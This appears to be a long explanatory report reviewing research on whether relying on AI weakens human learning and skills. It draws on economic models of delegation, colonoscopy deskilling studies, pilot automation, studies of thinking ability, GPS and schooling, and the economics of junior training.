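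In the chess trial, players could press a button to have the AI do what they were practising. The economics tutor could explain the chapter but could not take the test, and students earned money for each correct answer. They had little to gain from a shortcut, since they also had to stay for the full 25 minutes and could not open other websites. Freedom to choose seems most harmful when the AI can do the practice for learners and letting it do so brings them an immediate reward.

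### AI as a self-control problem

Economists usually assume that an extra option cannot make people worse off, because they can ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, explain how AI could harm a junior researcher even if she never used it. In their model, she chooses in each period between a short project that pays off now and a long project that pays more later. She can do either project alone or give it to AI. While she is a beginner, AI is more likely to succeed than she is, but she becomes skilled only by working alone. Her payoff in each period is:

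payoff now − α × (best payoff available now − payoff now)² + discounted payoff next period

The middle term is the willpower she needs for self-control. It grows with the square of the immediate reward she gives up, so giving up twice as much takes four times as much willpower. The parameter α measures how hard she finds it to resist.

In an invented example, a beginner succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. A successful short project is worth 1 now, a successful long project is worth 2 after discounting, and α is 1. If she works alone on the long project before AI exists, she gives up an immediate reward worth 0.4 on average, and the self-control this takes lowers her payoff by 0.16. Once AI is available, she gives up 0.8, and self-control lowers her payoff by 0.64.

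| What she does as a beginner | Payoff before AI | Payoff once AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Long project, alone | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.96 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.80 |

Before AI, she does the long project and becomes skilled. Once AI is available, her best short-term option is to have it do the long project. Fudenberg and Levine call this "blowing off", because she still produces ambitious work but remains a beginner. If she found self-control harder, she might instead drop the long project and have AI do the short one, which they call "discouragement".

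In this example, a skilled researcher earns 1 in every period. By working alone, the beginner would lose 0.72 now and gain only 0.04 in each later period, so she would need 18 periods to recover the loss. A very patient researcher would still work alone, but she would now choose the short project because resisting AI has made the long one too unpleasant. AI would therefore have changed her work even though she didn't use it. Fudenberg and Levine call this "reversal", and it happens only if each additional bit of self-control is harder to exert than the last.

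AI can also push people to learn. A skilled researcher can always get a quick reward, and some people may prefer to stay beginners to avoid that temptation. AI tempts beginners with quick rewards too, which can give them less reason to remain beginners. This "encouragement" occurs only when long projects are very valuable, and it leaves the researcher worse off even though she learns more.

The model isn't based on data, and it treats AI use as all or nothing, so people in it can't ask for just a hint. In a more general version, people can learn while using AI, and even a patient researcher may sensibly use it if it teaches almost as much as working alone. The chess trial gives the basic idea some support. Many players said they would rather train with no tips, which they would have no reason to prefer if they could easily ignore the tip button. But the choice was hypothetical, and choosing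 no tips would also have removed the automatic alerts.

### When juniors compete

A junior with perfect self-control might still delegate work to AI because her colleagues do. In Smith Business Insight's *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good* (2026), Christopher Cotton, the economist who co-wrote the letter in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by making the selfish choice, whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had.

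For example, suppose two junior lawyers compete for one promotion, which each values at 10. The firm judges them on how many briefs they write. If both work the same way, each has a 50% chance of promotion. If only one delegates to AI, she has a 90% chance. Learning by working without AI is worth 3 to each lawyer. The table shows one lawyer's expected payoff.

| | Her colleague works alone | Her colleague delegates |
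|---|---|---|
| She works alone | 8 | 4 |
| She delegates | 9 | 5 |

She does better by delegating, whatever her colleague does. Her colleague reasons the same way, so each ends up with 5 when both could have had 8, and more willpower would not help either of them.

Delegating adds 4 to the value of juniors' chances, so the trap disappears if skill is worth more than 4 to them. Cotton expects expertise to become more valuable as it becomes rarer, which would make that more likely. But a junior who fears losing her job this year may not be able to wait for that reward. Cotton offers an argument but no measurements, so it is unclear how many workplaces fit it. In a firm where seniors know their juniors well, the number of briefs may matter much less.

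### Remedies

Tools that withhold answers work best under supervision. Hints prevented the loss in the Turkish school, where students practised in class. At home, students can open another chatbot. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a tutor that asked questions, which an instructor built for a course of about 15 students. He found it excellent for students willing to engage and useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". This is one teacher's experience, but Kapoor and colleagues' students also gave time pressure and lack of self-regulation as reasons for asking for solutions.

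There is better evidence for attempting a problem before getting help than for merely waiting. Kapur's research supports having students try a problem before it is explained, at least for older students learning concepts. The Berlin students who had to wait were only reading, so their result is little evidence about trying to solve a problem before asking. Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests, but the chess trial did not test either rule.

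People may also learn to ask for better help. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that guides people towards specific requests while they solve problems. Its users remembered more later than people with an ordinary assistant, although the two groups' immediate gains, of 1.9 and 1.2 points respectively, did not differ significantly. Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants could give feedback on use by default, for instance by telling a student that the assistant has solved five similar problems for her that week. A trainee could also look through her chat history for tasks she keeps handing over. Nobody has shown that either would work for months, and people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

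Employers have even less evidence, because these trials used students, chess players and people recruited online. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, in which juniors would get access to more AI as they gained skill, but their model doesn't show how long each stage should last. A firm could also set aside some work for juniors to do without AI. That would protect practice on those tasks but slow the work, and juniors might use AI anyway if the firm still judged them only on speed.

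Tests without AI would directly address the incentive to delegate. Cotton wants universities to base grades less on take-home work and more on what students can show without AI. The instructor with the question-asking tutor lets students use AI for a project, then has each of them defend it in a one-to-one conversation. A law firm could similarly test juniors by having them explain the reasoning behind a draft, as in the earlier exercise. The firm could still reward output. In the example of the two lawyers, the test would only need to reduce the advantage of delegating from 40 percentage points to less than 30, because learning would then be worth more to each of them than the better chance of promotion.

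## Whether trained professionals lose skills they had

Professionals who were already good at their work before AI arrived risk losing some of their skill. In a survey of US health-care workers that Scientific American reported in July 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most direct evidence of such losses comes from doctors who inspect the bowel for early signs of cancer. The evidence from airline pilots covers a longer period, but it concerns older kinds of automation.

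### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so hospitals use the rate to judge how well doctors perform colonoscopies.

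Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the clinics introduced the system.

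The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The result is compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Only four improved. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

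The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. Any adenomas they missed may have been mostly less serious ones. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study could not rule out a fall of nearly half in how often doctors found them.

### What else could explain the fall

The researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The biggest known change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics gave the freed-up appointments to patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period (648 without AI and 734 with it), compared with 795 in the first.

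These figures suggest that the doctors were busier and may have hurried. But the figures include only diagnostic examinations, and the doctors no longer had screening examinations to do, so their total workload may not have risen. The best check would be the time they spent inspecting each bowel, but the researchers did not have that data.

A change in the mix of patients is at least as plausible an explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so if the share of younger patients rose by ten percentage points, the detection rate would fall by about two points. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the estimated effect of AI hardly changed. But they could not adjust for every other way in which patients from the waiting list might differ from the rest, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

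The fall also varied greatly between clinics.

| Clinic | Detection rate before AI | Unaided rate after AI arrived | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |

Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the first three months had been unusually good for the group as a whole.

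About two thirds of the total fall also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Nothing in the study explains why women would lose more skill than men, and the difference may just reflect how these five doctors and their patients changed.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without it but fewer than the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the doctors had become worse only at working alone, AI should have made up for at least some of the loss. If the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is real, it suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors looked less carefully even with AI.

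### Forgetting or paying less attention

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably did not forget what an adenoma looks like, because they had decades of experience and were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively when the AI is off.

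van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If the AI reliably watches for growths, the doctor can concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel, since the AI can mark only what the camera sees. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

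### Two studies that found no loss

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked adenoma detection rates. Unaided detection did not decline. It continued to improve among doctors whose rate had been at least 25% before AI arrived, and did not change significantly among the others.

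*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, left out beginners and had developers of the AI system among its authors. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so any improvement over the three years for other reasons could hide a loss caused by AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers put the numbers at 31 without AI and 16 with it. They argue that these cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across and would be hard to overlook, so the groups probably differed in some way that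 the matching had missed. That explanation is plausible, but it weakens their main result, because if such differences changed over the three years, they could have hidden a fall in unaided detection.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Norway that comes closer to a direct test. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often each doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

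| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors neither gained from the AI nor lost detectable skill afterwards, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. Their rate was also higher after the AI was removed than before they had it, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates before AI each did 25 or fewer examinations after it was removed, which raised the group's average. The group also had many months of extra experience by then, so a small loss from AI could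 have cancelled out a normal improvement.

The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people no longer expect help, as it might if the doctors had become less attentive rather than forgotten what they knew. The Norwegian trial also ignored growths smaller than five millimetres, and the Polish study found no change in advanced adenomas, so a loss limited to small growths would fit both. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have paid the AI little attention, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills because it hadn't changed how they worked.

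How much any loss of skill matters depends partly on whether professionals keep access to AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where access to AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. If that benefit lasts and the system rarely fails, a hospital might accept a modest loss in unaided detection. The study did not measure how well those doctors could detect adenomas without AI.

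### What airline pilots keep and lose

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they rarely use also applies to airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised.

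The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide on the next navigational step or recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The researchers had no scores from before the pilots began to use automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. But the pattern suggests that supervising a machine preserves mental skills only if the supervisor keeps thinking about the task.

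Manual control can also suffer. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that recent practice predicted how precisely they flew by hand better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots get less of that practice because they make fewer landings. A pilot may therefore keep the basic skill for years but fly less precisely until she practises again.

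Regulators responded by encouraging practice rather than restricting automation. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that manual handling errors had increased and encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Airlines also test pilots regularly in simulators, where a mistake harms nobody. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar practice for hospitals, but a doctor who switches off the AI during a real examination may miss a growth it would have marked. Hospitals would have to weigh that risk or use simulated examinations.

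### How skills fade and come back

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 studies of people who had stopped using a skill, and found that physical skills faded less than mental ones. This helps explain why pilots had more trouble with thinking than with steering. After more than a year without using the skill, the average person did worse than about 92 of every 100 people had done before the break, a drop of about 1.4 standard deviations.

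These figures are a poor forecast for a professional who uses AI. The people in the pooled studies had stopped practising altogether, while a lawyer who checks AI drafts still reads contracts every day. Someone with decades of practice is also likely to forget more slowly than someone who has just finished a course. The figures are more relevant to tasks that a professional hands over completely to AI.

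A skill that has faded is also easier to learn again than it was to learn the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and relearning them later. After 31 days, he could no longer recite a list, but relearning it took about a fifth less time than learning it had. He was his only subject, and syllables are much simpler than navigation or diagnosis. But the basic finding has held up, so a test of what someone can do today may underestimate what they could do after a short refresher.

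### People who train with AI from the start

Evidence that experienced people keep or quickly recover their skills is little reassurance about beginners, because a beginner who never learned a skill has nothing to recover. If a specialist's detection rate falls, her hospital can ask her to practise without AI for a while. A trainee with the same low rate may need the training she missed, and there is no earlier record of her performance to show that anything is wrong.

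In the correspondence about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for AI markings may never learn to search the bowel systematically. The little evidence available suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new doctors in Kraków, three trained with AI and three without. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies alone. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, although the time records were incomplete.

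Orzeszko and colleagues think the alerts taught trainees to look closely, because they had to check each one, including the many false alarms. That would resemble the quick feedback of deliberate practice. But the trainees were not randomly assigned, and they had different mentors. Although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only two groups of three trainees. In another study the researchers cite, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap could easily reflect which trainees were in each group.

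We could learn little about chatbots even from a larger study of this kind. A colonoscopy system marks a spot, and the doctor still has to move the camera, judge the growth and remove it. A chatbot can do much more of a trainee's work, including the reasoning. The pilots' experience is a reason for concern because they had the most trouble with mental skills, which are closer to the work of a lawyer or an analyst than steering is. But all of them had learned to fly by hand, so their results don't show what happens to people who skip that stage.

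A skill that a generation never learns may also stop mattering. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, who remembers worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it does not cover how patients fared before the new methods could replace the missing skill.

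## Whether heavy AI use weakens general thinking ability

Someone who gets out of practice at one task, such as finding adenomas or flying without a map display, can still reason well about everything else. Some researchers fear that people who regularly leave their thinking to AI become worse at thinking in general. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites warnings of "broad and intergenerational cognitive atrophy". But the studies people usually cite for this claim measured brain activity during a task or asked people about their own thinking, and none shows that AI lowered anyone's general ability. Research on schooling gives a better reason to take the possibility seriously, at least for children.

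### What would count as evidence

The claim is mainly about fluid intelligence, which psychologists test with unfamiliar problems, such as completing a pattern of shapes. They report the results as IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to use AI heavily or hardly at all for many months, and test their reasoning without AI before and after. It would use several kinds of test, because a lower score on one might only mean people were out of practice at that kind of puzzle. It would test them again after a few weeks without AI. If their scores recovered quickly, they had probably got used to making less effort rather than lost the ability to reason.

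The experiment would also need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 3 IQ points (0.2 SD) from the final scores alone. Researchers could use fewer people if they adjusted for the earlier scores.

According to Jolakoski and colleagues, the early studies of AI and thinking have not shown any decline that persists after people stop using AI. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use with 981 people. Trials of about this size are therefore feasible, but this one measured loneliness and emotional dependence, not reasoning.

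### Brain recordings of essay writers

The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), recorded the brain activity of 54 adults, mostly students at universities around Boston, while they wrote essays. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to use ChatGPT, 18 to use a search engine with AI answers turned off, and 18 to use no tools. Over four months, each person wrote three essays, with 20 minutes for each, on questions such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support.

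Everyone wore a headset with 32 electrodes that recorded electrical signals from the brain. The researchers calculated "connectivity", or how strongly the signal at one electrode predicted the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

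After each session, the researchers asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many quoted one correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Second | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Third | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The zero in the first row probably means that the ChatGPT users hadn't paid attention to the wording of their essays. Most of them could quote their essays in the next session, once they knew the question was coming, and a person whose memory had got worse would not recover that quickly.

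The study's fourth session came closest to testing for a lasting effect. Of the eighteen people who came back, the nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and the nine who had written alone now used ChatGPT. According to the interview results, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote their new essay correctly, compared with one of the nine who had just switched to ChatGPT. If these figures are right, recall depended on how people wrote that day's essay, not on how they had written the earlier ones.

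The brain recordings also look less worrying when compared with the first session of the group without tools. When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their connectivity was higher than that group's had been in its first session, though lower than in its third. The first session is arguably the fairer comparison because the former ChatGPT users were also writing their first essay of the study without tools. The comparison is still unequal because they had already written about the same topic with ChatGPT.

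Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several objections to the study:

- It was too small. They estimate that a design like this needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, and it is unclear how fully they corrected for this. At the usual threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant even if ChatGPT made no difference.
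- The paper contradicts itself on the fourth session. Its discussion reverses the interview results and credits the people who had switched to ChatGPT with the better quoting.
- People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people with no tools, although they also had outside help. This doesn't fit the idea that the debt grows with the amount of help.

Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting one sentence is a good measure of learning. The study's researchers had also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report how well participants did.

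Even without these problems, weaker connectivity during a task would not show a loss of ability. A person taking the lift uses her leg muscles less than someone climbing the stairs, but that doesn't show that her legs have become weaker. By the third session, the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting, so they were no longer doing the same task as people who wrote every sentence.

Lower brain activity can even be a sign of skill. Connectivity also fell over time among people who used ChatGPT or a search engine, and Kosmyna and colleagues describe part of this fall as consistent with "neural efficiency", meaning that a familiar task takes less work. Lower connectivity can therefore mean either that someone is contributing less or that she has become better at the task. Testing what she can do alone would distinguish the two.

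Kosmyna told TIME that she released the results before peer review because she feared a policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten". She added that "developing brains are at the highest risk". The worry is reasonable, but her study included nobody under 18.

### Surveys of critical thinking

Gerlich (2025) surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. According to *PAUSE*, the link was strongest among younger people, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for it. Heavier AI users offloaded more, and people who offloaded more scored lower.

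This pattern would appear if AI weakened people's thinking by encouraging them to offload it, but also if people who dislike hard thinking offload more and therefore use more AI. Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment gives some support to the second explanation, since people who took more answers from the AI also tended to enjoy hard thinking less. Gerlich's survey can't show which came first because all the data were collected at one time.

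It is also unclear how well the scores reflect ability. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists the outcome as self-reported critical thinking and notes that the article has since been corrected. Jolakoski and colleagues describe the outcomes as "self-reported or measured".

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) adds that the workers described their thinking as shifting away from producing the work and toward checking facts, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

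These reports describe how much effort people put into particular tasks, not their ability. Someone who trusts a calculator thinks less about long division while using it, which is usually reasonable. The findings are more relevant to mis-skilling, because a worker who trusts the AI too much may accept its mistakes.

A 2026 survey by Subramanya and colleagues followed knowledge workers over time but questioned them only twice. According to *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), people who used AI more intensively felt more dependent on it, and those who felt more dependent were more likely to believe that their skills had declined. The survey didn't test whether their skills had declined, and people often judge their own skills poorly.

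*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies combine questions about everyday AI use with an objective test of unaided reasoning. Such a test would avoid relying on people's own reports of their reasoning, but it would not account for existing differences between people who choose to use AI and those who don't. The ten years of mathematics records that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed cover a much longer period, but they show what students retained of particular topics, not how well they reason about unfamiliar problems.

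Jolakoski and colleagues built a mathematical model of how AI could affect people's abilities over a lifetime. In the model, reasoning ability helps people gain knowledge. If AI weakens that link beyond a certain point, the stable level at which a person's abilities would otherwise settle disappears. A small further increase in AI use could then have a large effect, which would be more serious than a gradual decline. The model also allows AI to improve people's abilities, and Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a hypothesis. They show that it is mathematically possible under certain assumptions, but give no evidence that those assumptions are true.

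### Search engines and satellite navigation

People had similar worries about earlier technologies. In a much-cited 2011 paper, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remembered less information when they expected to have access to it later, but were better at remembering where to find it. In another experiment, students who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the print colour of words such as "Google". The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet, which distracts them from the colour.

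Other researchers have failed to reproduce the colour-naming result. A large replication project found no significant effect in 2018, but Sparrow objected that it had changed the design, for example by showing each word several times. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, followed her advice more closely and tested 117 people, 89 of whom were in the final analysis. After hard questions, those 89 took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of internet words and 825 for other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

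These replications did not test the finding about memory, so they do not refute it. But that finding does not show that anyone's memory got worse. A person who doesn't memorise a phone number because it is in her phone may still be able to memorise one when she needs to.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate effect of internet searching. But it combined very different outcomes, including brain recordings and people's confidence in their own memory. The results ranged from −0.85 SD to an implausible 4.38 SD, which would mean almost no overlap between the two groups. An average of such different results can't show how much searching affects memory, if at all.

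Research on satellite navigation comes closer to measuring an ability. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 young drivers in Montreal in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations were weak, at −0.26 and −0.22, so GPS use explained about 5% to 7% of the differences between people.

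About three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, including the maps (a correlation of −0.52). With so few people, this estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with correlations from −0.21 to −0.79.

Drivers with poor spatial memory may have relied on GPS more from the start. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower than other people did. But the ratings did not predict how well drivers did on one of the two mazes, and on part of the other, drivers who rated themselves higher did worse. The ratings therefore can't rule out this explanation.

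If GPS did cause a decline, it seems to have been limited to spatial skills. The 13 drivers' scores on the study's standard psychological tests of memory and non-verbal intelligence did not change over the three years. *How is GPS used?* cites evidence of a somewhat wider link. People who rely more on GPS are worse at mentally rotating objects and imagining a scene from another viewpoint, but these are still spatial skills, and the evidence is again correlational.

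*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against the idea that computers generally weaken thinking, but people whose thinking is already declining may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern. The analysis also covered digital technology in general, most of which does much less of people's thinking for them than a chatbot can.

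### What training and schooling suggest

Research on training gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which practising one task improves similar ones, from far transfer, in which it improves unrelated ones. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined meta-analyses covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. The training programmes included memory exercises, video games, music and chess.

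Sala and colleagues found that memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.2 standard deviations, after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. With the same corrections, the training had no effect on unrelated abilities such as reasoning. This fits an idea from 1901 that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

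If months of chess don't improve people's general reasoning, giving up one mental task probably won't weaken it. A lawyer who stops drafting contracts may get worse at drafting them, but she probably won't get worse at planning a journey or following a scientific argument.

However, the people in these studies did the exercises on top of lives that already involved a lot of thinking. Extra vitamin C does little for a well-fed person, even though going without it causes illness. Similarly, someone who thinks hard all day may gain nothing from an extra hour of memory exercises, yet still lose something by giving up most of her thinking. Few people have given up that much so far, and the training studies can't show what would happen to them.

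Research on schooling comes closer to answering this, because school demands effort across many subjects for years. More intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate its effect on intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018) pooled studies that used three methods to get around this problem.

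| What researchers compared | People | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|---|
| People with more or less education, adjusting for an earlier test | 51,645 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People affected or unaffected by reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before or after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 IQ points |

The second row is the most useful here. In Norway, for example, a 1960s reform added two years of compulsory schooling, but districts introduced it at different times, so researchers could compare young men from different districts on the military's intelligence test. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling. Across all the studies of reforms, schooling also improved scores on tests of fluid intelligence, and the gains had not clearly faded by late middle age or beyond.

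The figure in the third row is probably too high for this purpose. It comes mostly from children aged about ten, and many of their tests covered subjects taught at school. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

The schooling results don't necessarily contradict the research on transfer. School may teach many separate skills that each help with some part of an intelligence test, without improving any underlying general ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether it does, because most of the studies reported individual tests. The distinction may matter little for a student who delegates her work in every subject, since she could fall behind on a broad range of tests either way.

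How much AI could reduce these gains depends on why they occur. School may teach material that helps directly with the tests, or it may train children to think abstractly, concentrate and control themselves. A student who delegates her homework to AI still attends lessons and would keep some of these benefits. But if the gains come from better concentration, the slight drop in persistence that Grace Liu and colleagues found after a few minutes with AI would be more worrying, provided it lasts and builds up over years.

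The schooling figures suggest roughly how large the harm could be. Suppose that delegating work to AI makes a student gain a quarter less from a year of school than she normally would. If the normal gain is 1 to 5 points, she would end the year about 0.25 to 1.25 points lower than she otherwise would have. After four years, the gap would be 1 to 5 points if the losses add up. Her reasoning would still have improved, so this would be a general form of never-skilling rather than a decline. It would also be hard to detect, because an experiment that compared only final scores would need about 14,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a half-point gap.

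There is less evidence about adults who have finished their education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that the benefits of schooling may last into old age partly because educated people go on to do complex work. If so, the effect of AI on adults may depend on how it changes their jobs. An employee has less to think about than before if the job becomes only forwarding an AI system's drafts, but may have more if it becomes directing several AI systems on a difficult project.

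## Whether beginners will still get the work that trains them

AI could leave a profession short of experts even if it doesn't weaken anyone's thinking. If it does the routine work that firms used to give juniors, firms may hire fewer of them, or hire them and give them less work to learn from. Economists have modelled how this could happen. US payroll data show that young workers' position is worsening in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

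### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has learned them. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains that professional firms train juniors anyway because they can sell the work juniors do while learning. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers her salary and repays the firm for teaching her.

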